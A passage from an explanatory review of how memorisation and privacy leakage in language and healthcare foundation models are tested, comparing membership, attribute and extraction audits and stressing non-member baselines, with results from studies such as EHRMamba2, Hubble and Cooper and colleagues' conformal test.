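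Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) audited one such model, EHRMamba2, in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*. Its training data came from MIMIC-IV, a large public set of de-identified hospital records. For each patient, they prompted the model with part of the record, after removing any codes directly related to a sensitive condition, and checked whether the generated continuation contained that condition. The AUC measures how well the model's output separated patients who had the condition from those who did not:

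| Information in the prompt | Infectious disease | Substance abuse | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 0.548 | 0.622 | 0.604 |
| First 10 codes | 0.672 | 0.706 | 0.669 |
| First 20 codes | 0.697 | 0.719 | 0.681 |
| First 50 codes | 0.742 | 0.751 | 0.724 |

The category of infectious disease includes HIV, tuberculosis, and hepatitis B and C. Tonekaboni and colleagues note that the model is more likely to reveal sensitive codes when the prompt contains more information, and they treat each such case as needing further investigation. However, they report no comparison with held-out patients for this sensitivity test. The rising AUC is therefore consistent with both leakage and a model that has learned which symptoms and tests go with which diseases.

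Their own cases show the ambiguity. They flagged a prompt if more than 30% of its continuations included the sensitive condition. For one flagged patient with a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell, the model predicted HIV, which they interpreted as reasonable clinical inference. For another, a 48-year-old with a history of falls, the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations. They considered this suspicious because the prompt had no relevant cues. But falls are a fairly plausible sign of heavy drinking, and only the same test on similar patients outside the training data could show whether the model was recalling this patient.

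They tried to separate recall from inference by changing only the patient's age in the flagged prompts, rather than by using such a control group. If the model had memorised the patient, the sensitive prediction should disappear when the age no longer fits. If it had learned a general pattern, the prediction should hold for people of similar ages. In the two cases they show in detail, one of hepatitis C and one of alcohol abuse, the predictions were consistent across similar ages. The predicted probability of alcohol abuse fell for much older patients, which they interpret as a learned age pattern.

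They also checked the method on a toy model with a built-in rule that imitated memorisation, so that any sequence beginning with the digits 0 and 1 led to a rare digit, 9. The 9 appeared in every continuation of the original sequence, but in only about 2.5% of continuations after they changed the first digit. So the method works when the memorised fact depends on the exact detail that the tester changes. But a real model might recognise a patient from an unusual series of blood tests, and then changing the age would make no difference. And if a disease is much more common at some ages, changing the age will alter the prediction even if the model has memorised nothing.

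Tonekaboni and colleagues did use held-out patients in two other tests. In one, they compared the model's confidence on records from inside and outside the training set and found no significant difference. In the other, they trained a classifier to detect sensitive diagnoses from the model's internal representations of patients, and the classifier did little better than guessing. These results don't show strong memorisation, but they also don't provide the missing baseline for the AUCs in the table.

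Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) included that baseline in every test in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*. They trained their own smaller model, with 49.5 million parameters, on the records of 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients and held others out. They chose 300 training patients and 300 held-out patients whose records contained a diagnosis of depression. Each prompt was the shortest opening of the record that no other training patient shared, which was enough to single out the patient but gave few clinical clues. They generated 20 continuations per patient and counted how many included depression.

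| Patients | In the training data | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| With a depression diagnosis | 16.4% | 16.8% |
| Without one | 11.0% | 12.0% |

These figures are for the version of the model that predicted held-out records best. The model produced a depression diagnosis somewhat more often for patients who really had one, so the prompts carried some information. The difference was about as large for people outside the training data, so it reflects good guessing, not a leak. Under Anonymeter's formula, 16.4% against 16.8% gives a risk of −0.006. A tester who looked only at the first column might have reported that the model discloses depression.

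The comparison could still have missed a small number of badly exposed patients. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −2.6 to +1.6 percentage points. A gap of 1.6 points would arise if the model always recalled the diagnosis of about 2% of the depressed patients in the training data, roughly 550 people, and did as well on the rest as on patients outside the training data. The short prompts could also have been too weak to trigger recall, and in about a third of cases the first depression code comes so late in the record that the continuation might have stopped before reaching it. Stibbe and colleagues accept that their result does not exclude memorisation.

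They also gave the model longer openings and asked it to reproduce the next 100 codes of 3,000 training patients and 3,000 held-out patients. Accuracy improved with more context in both groups, and the gap between them never exceeded 0.7 points. This makes it more likely that EHRMamba2's rising AUCs mostly reflect clinical prediction, but the two models differ, and only a control group for EHRMamba2 could show whether this is true.

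### What a random label can show

Stibbe and colleagues then trained a second copy of their model with canaries. They randomly assigned each patient the label A or B and added it to the end of the record. A patient's medical history cannot predict a random label, so if the model favours the correct label for training patients, it must have retained something about those individual records.

| Model | AUC for training patients | AUC for held-out patients |
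|---|---|---|
| Full model, early in training | 0.512 | 0.503 |
| Full model, best version | 0.549 | 0.500 |
| Model overfitted to 1,000 patients | 1.000 | 0.500 |

The overfitted model is a positive control. It shows that the test detects heavy memorisation, so the full model's low figure is not simply the result of a broken test. The full model did memorise a little. Its figure of 0.549 is far outside the range expected by chance, partly because this test used all 228,508 patients rather than 300.

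In practice, an adversary could do almost nothing with this. The model gave the correct label a probability above 75% for only one training patient, and it gave the wrong label a probability that high for another. The adversary would also need to know the whole record that comes before the label.

The canary result cannot establish that the model leaks clinical facts, because a random letter at the end of a record is a different kind of information from a diagnosis. A real diagnosis may appear at every admission, and repetition tends to increase memorisation, so the canaries could understate the risk for some patients. But most diagnoses are fairly predictable, which makes the model less likely to store them individually. The test also measured a second model instead of the original. The two performed almost equally well on clinical prediction tasks, so they probably memorise to a similar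 extent, but Stibbe and colleagues treat this as only an indication.

Their method also requires the developer to train a model with canaries in it, which an outside auditor of a finished model cannot do. The approach extends to ordinary text if a developer has planted suitable material. For example, the training data for Hubble, a set of language models for studying memorisation, includes inserted biographies that testers can use for attribute attacks.

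### Inference from text that the user supplies

Language models complicate the test further because the adversary can put information about the target into the prompt. Suppose Ana's employer finds her forum post, in which she mentions her medicines and regular blood tests but never names her illness. He pastes it into a chatbot and asks what condition the writer has. The model answers HIV, and it would give the same answer if its training data contained nothing about Ana.

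In 2024, Robin Staab and colleagues showed that language models could infer traits such as location, income and sex from Reddit users' posts. This kind of inference is a serious privacy problem and may well be more common than leakage from training data. But an attribute test that counts it as leakage will overstate memorisation, because the model deduced the traits rather than recalling them.

A tester can tell a leaked fact from a good guess by running the same test on people who cannot have been in the training data, such as invented people or people who began posting after the training cutoff. If the model does equally well on them, it is guessing from the prompt. Short prompts also help because they give the model less to guess from. The 50-code prompts for EHRMamba2 contained a good part of each patient's history, whereas a prompt with only an age and a postcode contains much less.

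The remedies differ too. Deleting Ana's post from the training data would do nothing to stop her employer, because he supplies the post himself.

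## What do extraction tests that look for identifiers measure, and what do they miss?

Suppose Ana signed her forum post with her email address. An extraction test for identifiers gives the model the words just before the address and checks whether the model continues with the address. Testers have to decide how many attempts to allow and how close a match must be, so the test is less simple than it looks compared with a membership or attribute test. A model can also produce a correct address without having memorised it.

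### Scoring an extraction

Most testers split a training passage into a prefix and a suffix, often of 50 tokens each, and give the model the prefix. They use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. The passage counts as extracted if the output matches the suffix exactly.

*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows that extraction tests using greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, can miss text that users could easily obtain. In one example, a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model got the first 36 tokens of a suffix right, but it ranked the correct next token only second most likely, so the rest of the output diverged from the original. Many deployed models instead choose at random among the likely tokens. With that kind of sampling, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing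 the whole suffix correctly.

If a model produces a passage with probability p on each attempt, the chance that the passage appears at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the probability p of generating the suffix in one attempt is 16.2%, it takes about six attempts on average to generate it, and 17 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. The tester can calculate p without generating any text by multiplying the probabilities that the model gives to the suffix's tokens. For personal data, one success may be enough, since someone collecting phone numbers can often check elsewhere which ones are real.

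Exact matching also misses copies with small changes, so testers often allow a few edits or use a score such as BLEU, which measures how many short runs of text two passages share. The probability of a near-copy is harder to calculate than that of an exact copy because there are so many possible variants. Changing one token of a 50-token suffix gives about 5 million if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, search for the most probable variants and add up their probabilities, which gives a lower bound on the total probability of a near-copy.

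### From GPT-2 to a count of leaked addresses

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, generated 200,000 samples from the largest version of GPT-2 and inspected those to which the model assigned the highest probability. They found the full text of a software licence, and the Twitter handles and email addresses of well-known people. They also found many false positives, often repetitive text, to which the model assigned a high probability without having memorised them.

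Later researchers concentrated on personal identifiers. *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023) sorts the tests by what the adversary knows. An adversary who knows nothing about the training data and collects whatever identifiers come out is doing extraction. One who knows the text around a missing identifier is doing reconstruction, and one who also has a list of candidates is doing inference. Ana's employer would be doing inference if he had her post with the name removed and a list of his staff.

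In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) took 483 hand-checked email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from the Pile and gave Pythia models up to 80 tokens of the text before each one. With greedy decoding, the 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced 13.6% of these identifiers exactly. The rate was 19.6% for email addresses but only 3% to 5% for phone numbers. The smallest model they tested, with 160 million parameters, reproduced 2.7% of the identifiers.

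Checking by hand matters because software that searches for identifiers makes many mistakes. Subramani and colleagues' detector flagged 1.28 million strings in the Pile as phone numbers without a country code, but they estimate that only about 278,000 were. One typical mistake is 2147483647, the largest signed 32-bit integer, which starts with a Dallas area code.

They also score partial matches, as

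1 − (edit distance between output and true identifier) / (length of the true identifier).

If Ana's address is ana.silva@gmail.com and the model writes somebody else's Gmail address of the same length, this score can be around 0.5 because about half of the characters are "@gmail.com". The reported average of more than 0.3 for email addresses is therefore weak evidence of memorisation.

The exact matches are better evidence, but Subramani and colleagues report no comparison with identifiers from documents outside the training data, so some of the 13.6% could be correct guesses. The true share could also be higher, because greedy decoding misses some memorised identifiers.

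### Comparing with text the model never saw

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* that reproducing a training text does not by itself prove memorisation. They asked an instruction-following version of OLMo 2 32B, a language model with public training data, to repeat Wikipedia passages word for word. It reproduced 70.1% of 3,000 passages from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 newer ones. Anyone who had tested only the training passages could have reported an extraction rate of 70%.

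A published test designed to be more demanding has the same flaw. It counts a quotation as memorised if the tester can find a prompt shorter than the quotation that makes the model produce it. Cooper and colleagues relaxed the success criterion slightly and got Llama 2 13B to pass the test for a famous line by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky, and also for something the basketball player Jalen Brunson said in 2026, long after the model was trained.

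Their remedy is a matched comparison. The tester collects control passages that are not in the training data but resemble the passages under test in source, format and length, and runs exactly the same procedure on both groups. Non-member baselines in attribute tests serve the same purpose. Cooper and colleagues turn the comparison into a conformal test, a statistical method that uses only the ranking of the scores. If N control passages have been scored, the p-value for a candidate passage is

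p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1).

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model has memorised Ana's post. As controls, he finds 19 posts that other patients wrote on the same forum after the model's training ended. For Ana's post and each control, he gives the model the first 50 tokens and calculates the probability that it writes the next 50. Ana's post scores 10⁻¹², one control scores 10⁻¹⁰, and the other 18 score less than 10⁻¹². The p-value is (1 + 1)/20 = 0.10. If Ana's post had scored higher than all 19 controls, the p-value would have been 1/20 = 0.05.

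If the model had never seen Ana's post, and the post were otherwise like the controls, it would be equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it would come first by chance one time in 20. This test doesn't assume that scores follow a bell curve, but with 19 controls the p-value can never be below 0.05. A tester who wants a false-positive rate of 0.1% needs at least 999 controls. With the 5,000 that Cooper and colleagues used, a candidate has to score higher than the fifth-highest control, which gives a false-positive rate of 5/5,001, or just under 0.1%.

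The test used the base version of OLMo 2 32B, with 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after its training cutoff. The model received 50 tokens of each passage and had to produce the next 10 or the next 50.

| | 10-token endings | 50-token endings |
|---|---|---|
| Training passages reproduced exactly, greedy decoding | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive rate, from the non-training passages | 1.84% | 0.04% |
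| Second row as a share of the first | 24% | about 5% |
| Probability needed to claim memorisation at a 0.1% false-positive rate | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Training passages above that probability, minus the false-positive rate | 1.06% | 2.64% |

For 10-token endings, the model reproduced non-training text about 24% as often as training text, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions could be due to predictability. Short endings give a much higher raw extraction rate, but long ones reveal more memorisation. A model can complete many short endings just by predicting fluent text, so a correct completion is evidence of memorisation only if the model was almost certain of it. For a 50-token ending, a probability of about 1 in 112,000 is already high enough to suggest memorisation.

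A few bad controls can distort the result. Cooper and colleagues found that 12 of the 5,000 newer passages they used as controls were copies or near-copies of training text. Removing them raised the estimated rate of memorisation at the strictest threshold from 0.44% to 3.06%. Mistakes of this kind make the test underestimate memorisation, which is better than overestimating it.

The choice of controls could also cause the opposite error. Das and colleagues' blind classifiers separated older from newer Wikipedia passages without using a model, so passages from before and after a cutoff differ somewhat. A 2024 entry about new events may be harder to predict than an unseen entry from 2022. The threshold would then be too low, and the real false-positive rate would be above 0.1%. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge this risk in general terms and say testers can only do their best to match the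 two groups.

The conformal test is itself a membership test, as its developers also point out. It compares many passages under one model, so it needs no reference models, unlike LiRA, which compares one passage across many models. A passage that does not clear the threshold may still be in the training data, and the model may even have memorised it.

### Completing text that is not in the training data

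The matched comparison depends on knowing which texts the model never saw. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, show how difficult that is. They trained language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. They then collected every 50-token document opening whose second half the model reproduced exactly when given the first, which came to about 152,000 for the 1.6-billion-parameter model. They deleted those sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch.

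With only exact copies deleted, the new models could still complete up to 40% of the sequences word for word. About 1% of the sequences survived a much stricter filter, which deleted any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a listed sequence.

Liu and colleagues searched the training data for a random sample of the sequences that survived the filters and found a near-duplicate of each one. Under stricter filters, more of the remaining sequences were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no case of a model creatively producing an unfamiliar text.

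A model can learn a text word for word from near-duplicates. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues took passages written after the models' training and made up to 2,000 copies of each, replacing different tokens with random ones each time. Each copy contained only fragments of the original, but together the copies contained all of it. Even when half of the tokens in each copy were random, a model with only 0.5 billion parameters learned to reproduce the original exactly.

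Cooper and colleagues list this study among those that present extraction as unreliable evidence of memorisation. They reply that a near-duplicate of a training text should itself count as a member, so completing one is memorisation. Liu and colleagues largely agree, and describe many of these sequences as de facto members. They mainly criticise the common definition of membership, which relies on overlapping runs of tokens. The two groups therefore disagree less than they appear to, and both would reject a claim that a text is absent from the training data merely because an exact search doesn't find it.

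If other sites quoted Ana's post, a developer could remove the forum page from the training data and truthfully say so, but the next model might still complete her sentence.

### Identifiers that the prompt gives away

Identifiers follow patterns, so a model can often guess them. Huang, Shao and Chang (2022), in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, tested models on emails from the energy company Enron. They left out the company's own addresses because most had the form first name, dot, last name, which made testing on them meaningless. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, rightly separate strings that merely look like addresses from those that occur in the training data, but a model can also guess a genuine address that occurs there.

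*Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of the identifier was already in the prompt. It divides the length of the longest string shared by the prompt and the identifier by the length of the identifier, with some adjustments for email addresses and phone numbers. For example, if a web page lists a phone number, 613 555 0142, and then a fax number, 613 555 0143, a prompt that includes the phone number already contains the first nine of the fax number's ten digits, so the overlap is 0.9.

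They tested three multilingual models trained on a public web corpus, in 32 languages. These are the results for the largest, with 13 billion parameters, when it received the 100 tokens that preceded each identifier:

| | Exact hits | Hit rate | Average overlap, hits | Average overlap, misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 527 | 1.08% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Phone numbers | 118 | 0.23% | 0.85 | 0.18 |

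When Luo and colleagues counted only prompts with an overlap below 0.5, the hit rate for email addresses was close to zero. Many of the phone numbers came from prompts that already contained most of the digits, as in the fax example.

In another test, the models were given only facts about a person, such as the name, and asked for the email address. This produced 172 correct addresses, of which 143 were Gmail addresses. In those, the part before the @ sign had an average overlap of 0.95 with the name. The test also produced 12 correct phone numbers, all of them Russian, and each was part of the email address in the prompt. The models also succeeded with people outside the training data when the overlap was high, which is strong evidence that they were guessing.

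Luo and colleagues then removed the cues and asked the models for lists of email addresses or phone numbers. The largest model produced 140 real email addresses and 2,074 real phone numbers, about 0.3% of what it generated in each case. They call this negligible, partly because many of the results were generic, such as addresses starting with "info@". That may be right, but 2,074 is a lot of phone numbers. Some would match real ones by chance, and without an estimate of how many, we can't tell from this figure whether the model leaks.

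The study justifies distrusting any leak rate that ignores cues, but its broader conclusion that memorisation is rare is less secure. Its largest model has 13 billion parameters, and that model's hit rate for email addresses was far below the 19.6% that Subramani and colleagues found with a smaller Pythia model. The two studies used different training data and languages, so the gap could have several causes. Excluding high-overlap prompts also excludes any memorised address that resembles its owner's name, as many work addresses do. A model might have memorised Ana's address from her post and also be able to produce it from the pattern, and the filter can't distinguish that case from a pure guess.

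### Memorised text that never comes out

Cooper and colleagues show how much memorised text an ordinary extraction test can miss. They tested Llama 3.1 70B on four books from its training data. As a control for each, they used a book that the same author published after the model's training cutoff, such as Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping* for *The Hunger Games*. They moved a window through each book and calculated the probability that the model, given 50 tokens, would write exactly the next 50. They used the highest probability in the control book as the threshold for the older one.

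Before setting the threshold, they removed old quotations from the controls. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for example, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which was almost certainly in the training data.

The thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. A 50-token passage has a probability of only 10⁻²⁷ even if the model gives each token a probability of about 0.29. The most predictable passage of new prose by the same author reached about that level, so any passage in the older book with a higher probability is more predictable than the model's general ability seems to explain. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, but only 31.3% of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. In the fourth book, the thriller *Killer Instinct*, only one passage exceeded the threshold.

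These percentages don't have a guaranteed false-positive rate, because the windows overlap and the threshold comes from a single book. But raising the thresholds by a factor of 100,000 only reduced the first to 55.6% and the second to 46.4%, so they don't depend on marginal cases.

Most of this text would never appear in practice. To have a 95% chance of seeing a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹, a user would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand per second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues take 100,000 attempts as a realistic limit. Within that limit, a user could obtain only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word, or 18.7% allowing up to five token edits per passage. They therefore propose that "extractable memorization" should require both a probability above that of matched controls and a realistic chance of appearing.

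An extraction test is a good way to estimate what users will see, but 12.3% greatly underestimates what the model has retained about the book. The same gap could exist for personal data. However, a famous novel appears on the web in far more copies and excerpts than a forum post, so the 68.5% is weak evidence of how much a model retains of what Ana wrote.

### Facts without identifiers, and paraphrases

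Identifier tests have a narrower target than book tests. The detectors in Subramani and colleagues' study look for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses because these have a recognisable format. They would miss a sentence saying that the only dentist in a certain village has HIV, which contains none of these but discloses the dentist's diagnosis to anyone who knows the village.

A test aimed at facts needs a different design, like the one Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) use in *TRAP*. They attached an invented patient code, such as ZYRA-4927, to each of a set of real clinical case reports and fine-tuned language models to give the diagnosis. They then asked for the diagnosis from the code alone. Medical knowledge can't help with this task, so a model that does better than chance must have memorised which patient has which disease.

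For a baseline, they trained a second model in the same way on the other half of the patients. Their score is the log-probability that the first model gives the correct diagnosis minus the log-probability that the second gives it. If the first model gives it a probability of 0.20 and the second 0.05, the score is about 1.4. The score can detect retention even if the first model would usually answer with a different disease, which an extraction test would record as a miss. In disclosure control terms, this is an attribute test with a non-member baseline. It requires control over the training, so it suits a hospital fine-tuning a model better than an outsider auditing a finished one.

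Paraphrase causes a similar problem. A model that writes "Ana has been HIV-positive since 2011" has disclosed her diagnosis even if her post used completely different words. Several studies show how much text matching can overlook:

- Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, compared 100,000 outputs of OLMo 2 13B with the data from its later training stages. Memorisation seemed negligible under string matching, although some outputs were obvious near-copies to a human reader.
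- *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) runs generated code to see whether it does the same thing as a training function. This finds copies that text similarity misses. It also uses a reference model, since a good model can write a common function without having seen that version.
- In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026), an intervention that reduced exact copying by a Pythia model raised the share of outputs that were merely close in meaning from 30.7% to 35.6%. Part of this rise may be automatic, because an exact copy with one word changed moves from the first group to the second.

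A model can thus pass a verbatim test and still retain the facts in its training data. *Apertus* (2025) reports that the Swiss model's verbatim recall stayed at baseline levels however often a text occurred in the training data. The model was trained with Goldfish loss, which skips some tokens of each passage so that the model never learns the whole sequence. This is progress against copying, but the result concerns only wording, and Liu and colleagues' results with damaged copies suggest that a model could still learn a text that occurs in several slightly different versions.

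Testers cannot rely on checking only the identifiers that occur most often. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that the frequency of a personal identifier in the training data was a poor predictor of whether the models memorised it. The researchers suspect that the surrounding text and the identifier's usefulness for the task matter more.

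### What a valid hit proves

Despite these gaps, an identifier test can give more concrete evidence of disclosure than the other tests. Suppose the model produces Ana's mobile number, the number is in the training data, and nothing in the prompt suggests it. The tester then knows who is affected, what the model discloses about her and how many attempts it takes. Anyone with access to the model can repeat the test. A membership score for the same post might depend on the order of the training data, as it did for many texts in the LiRA experiments, and would be hard to explain to Ana or a judge.

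Some identifiers also make the baseline easy to estimate. If the prompt reveals the first three digits of a ten-digit number and the other seven are effectively random, a guess has a one in 10 million chance of being right. This calculation fails when the remaining digits follow a pattern, as with the fax numbers, so the tester still has to read the prompt. Ten tokens of Wikipedia prose allow no comparable estimate, which is why short matches in ordinary text need so many controls.

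A correct guess can do harm too. If the model works out Ana's address from her name, her employer can write to her even if the model never saw the address. But her employer could probably have guessed it without the model. Before promising Ana that retraining without her post will help, the developer needs to know whether the model memorized the address or guessed it.

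## When the tests are run on the same model, do they agree?

Suppose a language model was trained on Ana's forum post. A tester checks whether the post was in the training data, whether the model discloses her diagnosis, and whether it reproduces her email address. The three results can differ without any of them being wrong.

### What one result implies about another

If the model reproduces a long stretch of Ana's post, and the tester has ruled out guessing, then the post or a close copy was in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) therefore treats extraction as one kind of membership test. The test's score is 1 if any prompt from an agreed set makes the model write the passage, and 0 otherwise. It misses most members because it ignores partial reproduction, but a score of 1 is strong evidence of membership if the passage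 is long and unpredictable and the prompt doesn't reveal it.

Failing to extract Ana's post is not evidence that the post was missing from the training data. A model doesn't memorise everything it trains on, and Cooper and colleagues' tests on books showed that it may never write out what it has memorised.

In theory, a good enough membership test could recover the missing text. *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (2026) proves a result of this kind, in which the adversary runs the test on every candidate in a set. Suppose the employer knows everything in Ana's clinic record except her viral load, which is between 1 and 1,000,000. He could test a million versions of the record, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the test would accept about 1,000 wrong ones. To single out the true version, he would need a rate of around one in a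 million. The wrong versions are also harder to reject than other people's records, because they differ from the true one in a single number. The proof therefore assumes a test that stays accurate on a specially constructed, difficult distribution of training data. Tests on pretrained language models are far less accurate than that for text that occurs only once.

An attribute attack can also serve as a membership test. In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) hide the sensitive value in a complete record, have the attack predict it, and label the record a member if the prediction is correct. If the attack is right for 30% of members and 20% of non-members, this test has a true-positive rate of 30% and a false-positive rate of 20%. The 10-point gap between these rates is the same gap that shows attribute disclosure. Yeom and colleagues conclude that attribute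 inference is at least as difficult as membership inference.

So an attribute leak implies some membership signal if the tester measured the leak against non-members. These implications can be weak in practice. In *Let the Privacy Games Begin!*, Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022) call one attack reducible to another if success at the second guarantees at least a fixed fraction c of that success at the first. They warn that if c is far below 1, the guaranteed success can be close to zero.

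A model can also disclose an attribute without reproducing any training text, for example by stating Ana's diagnosis in its own words. Each test can therefore fail while the model still leaks:

| Test that finds nothing | What may still be true |
|---|---|
| Membership test, averaged over many texts | The test is too weak, or the model exposes a few people badly |
| Attribute test with a non-member baseline | Membership is detectable, or the tester asked for the fact in the wrong way |
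| Verbatim extraction test | The text was in the training data, and the model may state its facts in other words |

### Hubble: known copies, known non-members

To compare the tests in practice, a tester needs a model whose training data they control. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of filtered web text. For each of the four combinations, they trained a standard model and a "perturbed" one, with extra texts inserted into its training data.

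The insertions included passages from books and recent Wikipedia articles, biographies of invented people, and chat logs. Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, although some smaller datasets used fewer levels. They also deleted 7,540 web documents that matched an inserted text, to keep the counts accurate. The insertions made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus. The texts with zero copies are true non-members, and because they were chosen at random, they have none of the differences in date or topic that made benchmarks such as WikiMIA unreliable.

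These are the AUCs of the simple loss test for models trained on 500 billion tokens:

| Copies in the training data | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, 8 billion parameters | 0.538 | 0.652 | 0.897 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Book passages, 8 billion parameters | 0.539 | 0.556 | 0.732 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Biographies, 1 billion parameters | 0.506 | 0.557 | 0.696 | 0.928 | 1.000 |
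| Book passages, 1 billion parameters | 0.520 | 0.504 | 0.552 | 0.730 | 0.999 |
| Book passages, standard 8-billion model, which never saw them | 0.522 | 0.486 | 0.495 | 0.540 | 0.545 |

The last row is a control. The standard model trained on none of these passages, so its AUCs differ from 0.5 only by chance, yet they reach 0.545. The 0.539 for passages that the perturbed model saw once is therefore hardly evidence of leakage. At 64 copies, membership is almost completely detectable in the larger model.

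The overall AUC depends on how many times each passage was repeated in the training data. When Wei and colleagues pooled all the inserted book passages, the AUC for the 8-billion-parameter model was 0.629, which does not describe the result for passages that appeared once or for those that appeared 64 times.

### Loss against verbatim reproduction

Wei and colleagues also ran a verbatim test on the inserted passages. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of a passage and checked whether its next 100 tokens matched the original. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, the loss showed statistically significant memorisation of Wikipedia passages at 4 copies, but the verbatim test showed none until 16. A developer who ran only the verbatim test could have missed the memorisation of passages that occurred four times.

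Both tests show more memorisation as the number of copies rises, but the loss shows it earlier. The loss can still be a poor way to decide whether a particular passage was in the training data, because a small shift in the average loss of many passages can be statistically significant even when the losses of members and non-members overlap almost entirely. In the model trained on 500 billion tokens, the AUC for book passages with four copies was only 0.556.

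### Facts from the biographies

Each biography gives an invented person's nationality, birthplace, date of birth, university, occupation, email address and a long random identification code. In one version of the attribute test, Wei and colleagues put each of ten candidate values (15 for email addresses) into the text and chose the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. In another, the model generated the value itself.

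The attack on the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens was close to 100% accurate with only 16 copies when the prompt contained most of the other facts. Accuracy fell considerably when the prompt contained only the person's name. This matters because Ana's employer is more likely to know her name than six facts from a document he has never seen.

The results also varied by type of fact. The models wrote email addresses accurately in every version of the attack. They could produce the identification code when the prompt contained the whole preceding biography, but given only the name, they continued with a generic statement instead. With the name and nationality in the prompt, choosing the occupation from the candidates worked less than half the time, even at high numbers of copies. A tester who asked only for the code, or only for the occupation, would have misjudged how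 much the models had retained.

Some correct answers are guesses, since even the standard models, which never saw the biographies, often inferred a nationality from a name. The biographies with zero copies serve as the non-member baseline for such cases.

Whether this counts as an attribute test or an extraction test is partly a matter of labels. A tester can run either one by giving the model the opening of a biography and asking it to continue. It is an identifier extraction test if the next fact is an email address and an attribute test if it is a birthplace.

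### Paraphrases and chats

Wei and colleagues then trained models on differently worded versions of each biography, all containing every fact. When the prompt included all the other facts, the attack on the 8-billion-parameter model chose the right value 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the model trained on exact copies. When the prompt included only the name, the model trained on paraphrases leaked more than the one trained on exact copies, at least when there were many copies. Wei and colleagues suggest that varied wording makes a model learn the facts rather than the exact text. The 1-billion-parameter model could not write out the facts at all after training on paraphrases, so the effect depended on model size.

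This is the clearest experimental case of attributes leaking when there is no repeated text to extract. So if several sites describe Ana's illness in different words, a model may be better at linking it to her name than if they had all copied her post.

The tests disagree in the opposite direction on the chats. Wei and colleagues inserted conversations between "chatbot" and a speaker with a random username, whose messages fitted a short personal description that was never in the training data. The models memorised the chats, but when given a username and asked which of ten descriptions fitted, they did little better than guessing. When given the description and asked for the username, the 8-billion-parameter model was right up to 34% of the time for chats with 64 copies, against 10% for guessing. A tester who asked only the first question would have concluded that the model disclosed nothing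 about the speakers' personalities.

### Corpus size and timing

In the 8-billion-parameter models, nearly every measure of memorisation rose more slowly with the number of copies when the same texts were inserted into a corpus of 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. Larger models needed fewer copies to memorise a text.

When the texts were inserted also mattered. Wei and colleagues inserted them only during certain parts of training in six more 1-billion-parameter models. The model trained on them only in the first quarter had forgotten them by the end, while the one trained on them only in the last quarter reproduced more of them than the ordinary perturbed model did.

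These changes affected the different measures in roughly the same way, so the tests broadly agree on which models memorise more. However, Wei and colleagues report the results by number of copies rather than for each text, so it is unclear whether the biographies with the highest membership scores are also the ones whose email addresses the model can write.

### Maricato's 83 documents

Maricato (2026), in *Leak It*, argues that the tests disagree and that auditors should prefer extraction. He studied the Pythia models using only text sampled from them, which is usually all that customers of a commercial model can get.

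For the membership test, he used Duan and colleagues' benchmark based on the Pile's training and test splits. He gave the model the first 64 tokens of each document, sampled up to 32 continuations, and scored them by how closely they matched the real continuation or one another. A blind classifier that used only which words each document contained had an AUC of 0.646. Adding the best sampling score raised the AUC by 0.009, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.009 to +0.024. He concludes that sampling adds no significant membership signal on average.

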